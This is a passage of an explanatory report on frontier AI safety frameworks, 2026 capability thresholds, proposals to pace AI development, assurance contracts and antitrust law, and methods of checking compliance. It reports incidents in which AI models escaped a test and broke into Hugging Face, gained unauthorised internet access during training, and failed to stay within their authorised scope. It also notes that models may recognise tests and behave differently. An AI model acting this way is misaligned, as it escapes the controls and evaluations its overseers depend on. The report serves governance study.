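A threshold usually depends on how much a model helps someone, so it needs a baseline for what that person could do without it. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates keep the baseline from rising with each release. If each company instead compared its new model with whatever was already on sale, the industry could reach a very dangerous capability in small steps without any company crossing a threshold.

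Anthropic began with precise rules and found them hard to keep. Its first policy required tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer between the scale of a tested model and the scale at which danger might begin. A year later, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes). It then extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, because the science of testing could not support it.

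The current policy goes further by replacing lists of required controls for future models with a demand for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A broad standard like this helps a company's own safety staff respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. It is much less useful as a common rule, because a competitor would have trouble proving that an argument was too weak, whereas anyone could see that a test was three days late.

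**Revision.** All twelve policies that METR compared allow for updates, which they need because a policy fixed in 2023 would still rely on that year's guesses. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to object beforehand. Anthropic could judge each model under the version in force when its training began, which would limit the temptation to rewrite the policy for a particular product while still allowing updates.

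Companies still decide for themselves whether a model may go ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations, senior leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the risk report.

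### What happened when models reached the lines in 2026

OpenAI first put its Critical threshold to real use with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, which was still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and set up monitoring of the model's reasoning during training and testing.

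On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. The new monitoring required about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. It formally designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later.

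Astra therefore went from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days. The rule allowed this because the Critical level requires adequate safeguards but does not ban release. OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*. A limited set of organisations received the model first, and paying customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers and acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

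The threshold did change OpenAI's behaviour, since the company accepted delays and costs before it was sure that Astra had crossed it. It is harder to say how much of the August slowdown was due to the threshold, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the tighter safeguards both to the evidence about Astra and to the July incident in which other OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an advocacy body, credits OpenAI with unusually full disclosure but objects that the company set the threshold, designed the scale and made the assessment itself.

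The stops that followed did not depend on a capability threshold. On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described such delays as taking more time to meet the company's safety standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and, according to InfoCom, said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

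These decisions show that companies will sometimes stop, and accept the losses, when no published threshold requires them to. But a competitor cannot plan around such a pause because it does not know in advance what will cause one or how long it will last.

OpenAI has begun to turn its new practices into rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. A review at every stage avoids disputes about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, but someone still has to decide what counts as passing.

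### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

Before any such test arrived, Anthropic rewrote its 2024 commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the steps Anthropic expects to take whatever others do from the more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to those measures on its own. The new version also requires Anthropic to publish risk reports every three to six months, and the company can still pause whenever it chooses.

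The new policy also contains promises that depend on competitors. In the table, an "advanced model" is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The last row describes a case the promises don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, an advanced model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
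| Strong evidence shows that every rival with an advanced model, or close to one, can contain the risk | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival presses ahead with weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

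A company that matches careful rivals is acting like a player in a stag hunt, but it needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which is hard to get because the companies are secretive. Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead no longer applies once its lead becomes small, which is also when the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model cuts its precautions.

*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI adopted a competitor clause earlier, in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mengesha finds a similar provision in Anthropic's earlier proposals and sees some merit in it because it is conditional and public. But the condition can only lead to weaker safeguards.

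Anthropic defends such clauses by arguing that a careful company gains little by stopping alone. If it pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. A strict promise that its managers would abandon under pressure might also be worse than a modest one they intend to keep, because rivals and regulators would be relying on the strict one.

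The opposing argument is that clauses like these could lower standards at every company. One company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second invokes its clause to weaken its own, and a third now sees two rivals with reduced protections. This could start without anyone acting in bad faith, because each company judges its rivals from outside and may wrongly believe that one of them has weakened its safeguards.

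The earlier example of nine careful developers and one careless one shows why each step can look harmless. The probability that all ten would avoid a disaster was about 67%. If one of the nine relaxes its safeguards until its own risk rises from 2% to 5%, that probability falls by only two percentage points, to about 65%. The company can truthfully say it has added little to a danger somebody else created. If all nine reason this way and relax their safeguards equally, the probability falls to 0.95⁹ × 0.80, or about 50%.

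Anthropic tries to guard against this by requiring that any report relying on such reasoning disclose how Anthropic's safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The events of 2026 don't settle which account is right. In July Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. OpenAI stopped training in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, then cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. So far, fear of careless rivals has weakened Anthropic's written commitments more visibly than its conduct.

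### Where the rules have failed

Vague triggers are the best-documented weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called OpenAI's High cyber threshold vague and its Critical threshold extremely high. The critique warned that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers long before it automated their work.

Anthropic has had similar trouble defining when AI is automating AI research, and admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". One of its tests is whether progress has doubled in speed. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9 times, so doubling the speed would mean growth of 81 times in a year. Anthropic must then judge whether AI plausibly caused much of the change. It clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July. Under the July version, AI could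 be speeding up research dramatically without meeting this test if other factors slowed overall progress enough to offset it. A separate test covers models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff.

Companies have also moved thresholds as their models approached them, or reduced what a threshold requires. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and adapt on its own should prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revision that removed persuasion from the framework. Anthropic gave technical reasons for its changes, and some revisions have tightened the rules, such as one that allowed Anthropic's trust to demand outside reviews. Still, a company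 that both sets a threshold and judges whether it has reached it can avoid the requirements by moving the threshold, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did so for that reason or because it had learned something new.

Tests can also miss dangers. Anthropic's weak tests in 2024 might have understated what its models could do, although the company thought a large error unlikely. Its current policy acknowledges that a more capable model may recognise a test and behave differently. Harm can also occur before a framework requires safeguards against it. The models in the Hugging Face incident were taking part in an internal evaluation, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical, the level at which its framework requires the risk to be sufficiently reduced during development. OpenAI later said that retrospective testing suggested its production safeguards would have prevented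 the breach, which implies that the evaluation ran without them.

Mengesha points to dangers that fall between categories. For example, a cyberattack might disable a biological laboratory's safety systems, and a company with separate thresholds for cyber and biological risks might have no plan for the combination.

Models can also improve faster than the rules are updated. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A policy that schedules tests every six months could miss a change of that size. When OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, most of the thresholds its models were approaching dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

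One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. After the jump in hacking scores, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High cyber capability. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it found that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research had become more subjective than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded the model was below the threshold.

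## Commitments that take effect only when others join

The competitor clause in OpenAI's framework can only weaken the company's safeguards. A company can instead promise to strengthen its safeguards once its rivals have made the same promise. Economists call this an assurance contract, a pledge that binds its signers only once enough others have signed. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding goal.

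An assurance contract for AI developers would have four steps:

1. Someone writes down what each signer will do, sets a deadline and names a judge of whether the terms have been met.
2. The terms include a participation threshold, the number or share of actors that must join before the agreement takes effect.
3. Developers sign separately, and a signature costs nothing yet.
4. If enough have signed by the deadline, the contract binds all the signers at once. Otherwise they are all free to carry on as before.

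Suppose five developers are considering a slowdown. If the slowdown holds, each developer gains 5, even if it didn't take part. Each developer that takes part loses 3 through lost sales and delayed research. A developer that slowed down alone would lose 3 and gain nothing. The contract removes that risk. The table shows how one developer's result depends on what the other four do.

| How many of the other four sign | All five needed: sign / refuse | Four needed: sign / refuse |
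|---|---|---|
| Four | 2 / 0 | 2 / 5 |
| Three | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Two or fewer | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

If all five must sign, a developer never does worse by signing, and it gains 2 if the others sign too. The contract removes the fear that makes cooperation fail in a stag hunt, that of being the only careful developer. But a single refusal stops the pact from taking effect, even if the company that refuses just thinks the danger is exaggerated. If each developer is 90% likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all five sign is only 59%.

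With a threshold of four, that figure rises to 92%, but each developer has a reason to refuse. If the other four sign, the fifth gains 5 by staying out and 2 by joining. Each would prefer to be the one that stays out, but if two stay out, the pact fails. When nobody knows who will stay out, the game has an equilibrium in which each developer signs with a probability of 8/11, or about 73%, and the pact takes effect only 58% of the time. The choice of threshold therefore depends on whether the designers worry more about a stubborn opponent or about free-riders.

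A contract that needs every developer's signature can still fail, because a developer that expects another to refuse gets 0 whether or not it signs, and so has no reason to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor pays the signers if the pact fails. If the payment is 1 and all five developers must sign, a developer that signs gets 2 if all the others sign and 1 if any of them refuses, while one that refuses gets 0. Signing is better whatever the others do, so all five sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

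Even with the payment, the fifth developer still prefers to stay out when only four are needed. A company that values the slowdown at 2 instead of 5 would lose 1 if the pact took effect, so it would refuse to sign if it expected the others to sign. The sponsor would then owe money to the four that signed.

### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

The example assumes that signers keep their word once the pact takes effect, but no court can force a sovereign state to remain in a treaty. In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett therefore asked which environmental treaties would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

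A variation on the example shows why large treaties struggle to meet this test. Suppose the benefits grow with membership, so that each developer that slows down gives all five a benefit of 1.2 but loses 3 itself. If all five take part, each gets 6 − 3 = 3. If one leaves, it gets 4.8 and loses nothing. The other four could threaten to abandon the slowdown, but the threat is not credible, because they would get 1.8 each by continuing and 0 by giving up. A second developer leaves for the same reason. The departures stop at three members, who get 0.6 each. If one of them left, the other two would lose 0.6 each by continuing, so they would give up, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.6.

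Barrett's general result is that many countries will stay in a self-enforcing treaty if it achieves little more than they would have achieved without it, but only a few will stay in if cooperation could achieve a great deal. A participation threshold solves this problem only if the benefit vanishes below the threshold, or if members can commit to stop cooperating when participation falls below it.

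The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The emissions condition prevented small emitters from bringing the treaty into force without the large ones. But after the United States, which had produced about 36% of those emissions, rejected the treaty in 2001, the other countries could reach 55% only if Russia, with about 17%, ratified it. Russia did so in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005 without the United States, the group's largest emitter, and Canada later withdrew.

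An AI pact could likewise take effect once companies with a set share of the computing power used for frontier models had joined, rather than a set number of companies. A dozen minor developers could not then trigger it without the leaders, but any company with a large enough share could block it or demand concessions for joining, as Russia did.

### Proposals to pause or pace AI

A pact also needs to specify when its members must act. Alaga and Schuett suggest in *Coordinated pausing* that tests for dangerous capabilities could decide this. When a model fails a test, the developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, which pause related work too. They resume only after studying the danger and taking adequate precautions. The scheme could be voluntary, contractual or compulsory. A contractual version would need a participation threshold that brings it into force, as well as the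 capability threshold that triggers a pause.

In 2026 the industry discussed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI across companies without necessarily stopping it. In July, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that drew more than 1,300 signatures. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to pace the whole frontier.

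The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not promise to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this one of the letter's strengths, because people could sign it without agreeing that a slowdown was needed yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Such knowledge is useful in a stag hunt, where each party benefits from cooperating only if the others do too. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend preparing for pacing now with policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

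On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slower pace of improvement. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and he feared that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. An extra year or two, he argued, would let researchers study current models and make later ones safer. His plan had three steps:

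1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to its systems and staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step most needs an assurance contract. Holland & Knight, a law firm, says companies might agree to limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. They might also agree that a model with a certain hacking ability must pass specified safety checks before development continues.

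For the third step, Amodei described a ladder of agreements with China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, it has four levels, of which the first is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and the last is a full pause. A ladder lets the parties begin where their interests conflict least, since a government that does not want terrorists to have such weapons gives up little by banning them. Each higher level requires the parties to give up more and is harder to check. Amodei called a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, and wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible.

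### What rivals endorsed and what they promised

OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support on the day the essay appeared. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised to let in independent evaluators, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Neither post included a pace, a starting date or the number of companies that had to join.

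| Proposal | Who endorsed it | What bound anyone |
|---|---|---|
| July request for pacing tools | More than 1,300 employees, OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | A public promise by each company, with no condition about others |
| Common limits on progress | Amodei; rivals supported pacing in general | Nothing |
| Agreements with China | Amodei | Nothing |

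None of these proposals became an assurance contract. The only firm promises concerned evaluators, and neither company made its promise conditional on anyone else's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei offers a theory of why a unilateral step can spread. He writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in it. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. A good example spreads most easily when following it requires little sacrifice, and admitting evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice for a company than falling a year behind.

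Some of the people whose agreement mattered most refused. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was in effect assuming that each company will stop when it needs to, which is true only if companies bear enough of the risk themselves.

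US President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He also said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If the winner takes everything, a developer or country has little reason to sign even when all the others do. Chinese state media also rejected the plan, with China Daily comparing it to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

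By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Anthropic's six-week training delay did not depend on what rivals did. But a law would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily, so it would not need a participation threshold within the United States.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Competition law normally treats agreements between rivals to cut output as harmful to customers. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts apply one of two tests, as Holland & Knight explain. Some agreements, such as price-fixing and "naked" limits on output (limits meant only to restrict competition), are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs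 the benefits to competition against the harm.

A slowdown pact could count as a limit on output because the companies would be agreeing to offer less capable models, or to release models later, than they would under competition. The pact may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court would not accept a defence that assumed competition itself was the problem, and supporters of pacing believe something close to that about AI.

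The companies would be in a stronger position if any restriction were a necessary part of genuine joint work. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow capability development together with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The table lists what companies might do together or alone, from safest to riskiest.

| Conduct | Likely position under US law |
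|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | Lawful, since there is no agreement |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for regulation | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| Companies share software flaws and signs of attack | Unlikely to cause concern if they leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Companies carry out safety research together | Usually judged under the rule of reason, with limited statutory protection |
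| Companies discuss release dates or training budgets | Closer to the line, because these are competitive decisions |
| Companies agree to slow down together | At serious risk of being an unlawful limit on output |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act provides the statutory protection for joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits the damages that private plaintiffs can recover from ventures that have notified the government. The Act was not written for pacts that restrict each member's own products. European Union law has a similar prohibition on anticompetitive agreements. It expressly covers agreements that limit technical development, but exempts some that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

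An assurance contract works because each company's promise depends on the others' promises, but those linked promises are also evidence of an agreement. If the companies left their intentions vague to avoid creating that evidence, they would lose the assurance. If the pact were unlawful, they also could not sue a member that broke it, because courts do not enforce illegal agreements.

### The regulators and the users' lawsuit

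US officials have been sceptical of a special exemption for AI but have left room for cooperation on safety. Mondaq, a legal news service, collects their statements from September 2026. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, considered the existing framework sufficient and offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern.

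The Justice Department was also considering new guidance. One model is a statement it issued with the FTC in 2014, when companies feared that sharing information about cyberattacks could break the law. The agencies explained that exchanging technical details of a threat was unlikely to do so. A company can also describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan.

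Guidance of this kind shows companies how an agency intends to use its discretion, but it cannot create an exemption that Congress has not passed or prevent states or private plaintiffs from suing. Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. Amodei's suggestion that the government mediate talks between companies would therefore need a proper legal basis.

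On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in a California federal court against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to coordinate a slowdown, and that the slowdown would reduce the value of subscriptions. They trace the coordination to the July employee statement.

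The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, ask for regulation or even ask for an exemption. They oppose a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control safety, so the suit does not depend on denying the danger.

The plaintiffs have to prove that there was an agreement, which is difficult. Public support for an idea is weaker evidence than a signed pact, and the July statement was a request to the government. But companies can break the Sherman Act without signing anything, because courts can infer an agreement from what rivals say and do. Anthropic's later delay would matter mainly if evidence showed that it depended on a competitor's promise.

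By 27 October the parties were still arguing over procedure. Koenig (2026) reported for Law360 that SpaceXAI wanted to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, and that the users urged the judge not to allow it. The dispute was about where the users could pursue their claims, so it did not indicate whether a slowdown agreement would be legal.

### An exemption and the risk of a cartel

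Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The best argument for a waiver is that guidance from regulators would not have stopped the users' lawsuit. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can normally recover three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may advise against even useful discussions. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

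Opponents argue that the useful discussions are already legal. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption, and Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, thinks existing laws are enough to deal with dangerous products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of trying to suspend the law so they could form a cartel, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

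The two sides are partly talking about different activities. Sharing news of a dangerous flaw probably needs no exemption, but an agreement to limit training might, and a waiver for conversations alone would not cover it.

The cartel objection is serious because an assurance contract works equally well for a cartel. In the example with five developers, each gained 5 if the slowdown held. That gain could come from a lower risk of catastrophe, or from higher prices and a break from expensive competition. The developers would sign in either case, although customers would benefit from a pact that lowered the risk and lose money from one that raised prices.

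Anthropic's critics point to its commercial interests. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, since Anthropic would accept a burden and then ask governments to impose it on everyone else. Townhall argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits more easily than start-ups can, whereas legal liability grows with the harm a product causes. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that heavy regulation could hold back open-source models, which may be Anthropic's most serious long-term competition.

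These are opinion pieces by opponents of the plan, and they infer motives from who might benefit. Some of the evidence counts against those motives. Anthropic delayed its own training without requiring its rivals to do the same, which a cartel member would not normally do. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that new legislation should not weaken companies' liability for harm. But a sincere company can design a rule that favours itself, so the terms of a pact matter more than its founders' motives. A pact is less likely to work as a cartel if it applies only to models above a stated level of danger, if new developers can join on the same terms as the founders, and if the restrictions end on a fixed date unless a public body renews them. Companies would also have to avoid discussing prices or customers.

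### Holdouts, disputed conditions and exits

A pact can fail before it starts if an important developer refuses to join. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models a two-player race and finds four possible situations. In one, both players pause, and in another, both race. An assurance contract suits the third, called Trust, in which both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the pause to catch up.

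The column argues that Amodei treats the contest with China as Subversion, which is why he wants controls on chip exports as well as a slowdown. But in the preprint's model, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and a chip shortage does not end it. That would make sharing evidence about dangerous incidents more valuable than the essay suggests. The model has only two players, and export controls could still provide more time, but it shows why a participation threshold alone would not persuade a country that wants to use the pause to overtake its rival.

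Members may also disagree about whether someone has met a condition. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to agree on how fast it is moving. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) points out that companies' separate capability thresholds don't provide a common benchmark.

Amodei compared a speed limit on AI's self-improvement to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, while a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty faced a similar problem and left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. AI developers could also start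 by limiting what they can measure, such as the computing power used in a declared training run, though Amodei concedes that companies may find ways round limits on inputs.

After a pact takes effect, one departure can end it. In the example with a threshold of four, exactly four developers sign in the stable outcome, so every member is essential. This discourages leaving, because a developer that leaves loses its gain of 2, but the pact also cannot survive a member that leaves by mistake, goes bankrupt or withdraws under a new chief executive. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes the commercial pressure to leave. Each week a company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers with a better model.

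Suppose each of five members has an independent 5% chance of leaving in any three-month period. A pact that ends with the first departure has a 36% chance of lasting a year (0.95²⁰), while one that can continue with four members has a 77% chance. Allowing for one departure helps only if the remaining members do not treat it as a reason to leave. OpenAI's competitor clause could encourage that reaction. To prevent a chain of departures, members could agree to give several months' notice before leaving and to keep their safeguards in place during that time. An outside judge could use the notice period to decide whether a reported breach really happened.

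## Checking whether members comply

An outside judge can decide whether a company broke its promise only if the judge can find out what the company did. Suppose a developer promises to protect the weights of its best model against theft. Checking that promise takes five steps:

1. Someone words the promise so precisely that people would recognise a breach. "Strong security" is too vague, but a rule that no employee can copy the weights alone would do.
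2. Someone decides what evidence would reveal a breach, such as records of who opened the files or the results of a staged break-in.
3. A checker obtains that evidence, or the part of it that the company hands over.
4. Someone pays the checker, and may be able to end the contract.
5. Someone learns the result. It may be the company's managers, its board, a regulator, its rivals or the public.

A rival deciding whether to keep to a slowdown needs to know the result of a compliance check on a company. If only that company's own managers learn the result, they can fix any fault it reveals, but the rival knows no more than before.

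Who selects the evidence also matters. Suppose a company's AI agents produce 1,000 transcripts, five of which show misconduct. An auditor who reads 100 random transcripts has a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 100, the chance may be zero. METR and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

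### What each method can detect

| Method | What the checker sees | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What the company decides to write | Missing policies, contradictions, changes since the last version | Anything the company leaves out or does not know |
| Outside audit | Agreed models, documents and staff, for a limited time | Weak tests and unsupported claims | Events before and after the audit, or outside its scope |
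| Embedded evaluator | Internal tools, training and conversations, over months | Near-accidents and informal departures from policy | Whatever the company keeps off the systems it opens |
| Government testing | A model, before or after its release | Dangerous abilities and security flaws | How the company behaves internally |
| Checks on computing use | Chips, electricity use and activity records | Large undeclared training runs | Whether the resulting model is safe |

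These methods work better in combination. For example, Anthropic wrote its own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and gave METR the unredacted text. METR (2026) reviewed both the report's argument and Anthropic's redactions in the public version.

Audits vary so much in depth that the word "audited" means little. AVERI, an auditing institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). They range from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A pact could specify the level its members must reach, so that a week of interviews would not be enough.

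A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them. MLCommons, an industry consortium, therefore keeps reserve sets of prompts that it can rotate into its AILuminate safety test. Three Google DeepMind researchers describe an arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, and they expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. MINT Research also reports on a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute, so secrecy required little computing time, at least in that case.

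Governments employ specialists in weapons and espionage whom a private auditor may not have. In 2025, testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, working under a voluntary agreement, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

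In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). But the government has kept its rulebook for these models private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Secrecy makes it harder for companies to prepare a model for the test, but competitors also cannot tell what passing the test shows about a model.

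Checks on computing use rely on estimating the size of a training run, which is roughly the number of chips multiplied by each chip's useful speed and by the running time. If 100,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days. An inspector who counts the chips at a site and confirms that they were doing other work that month can rule out a run of that size there, but not one spread across undeclared sites. Better algorithms also let a company build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a limit on computing becomes looser each year unless someone revises it.

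### How well companies kept earlier promises

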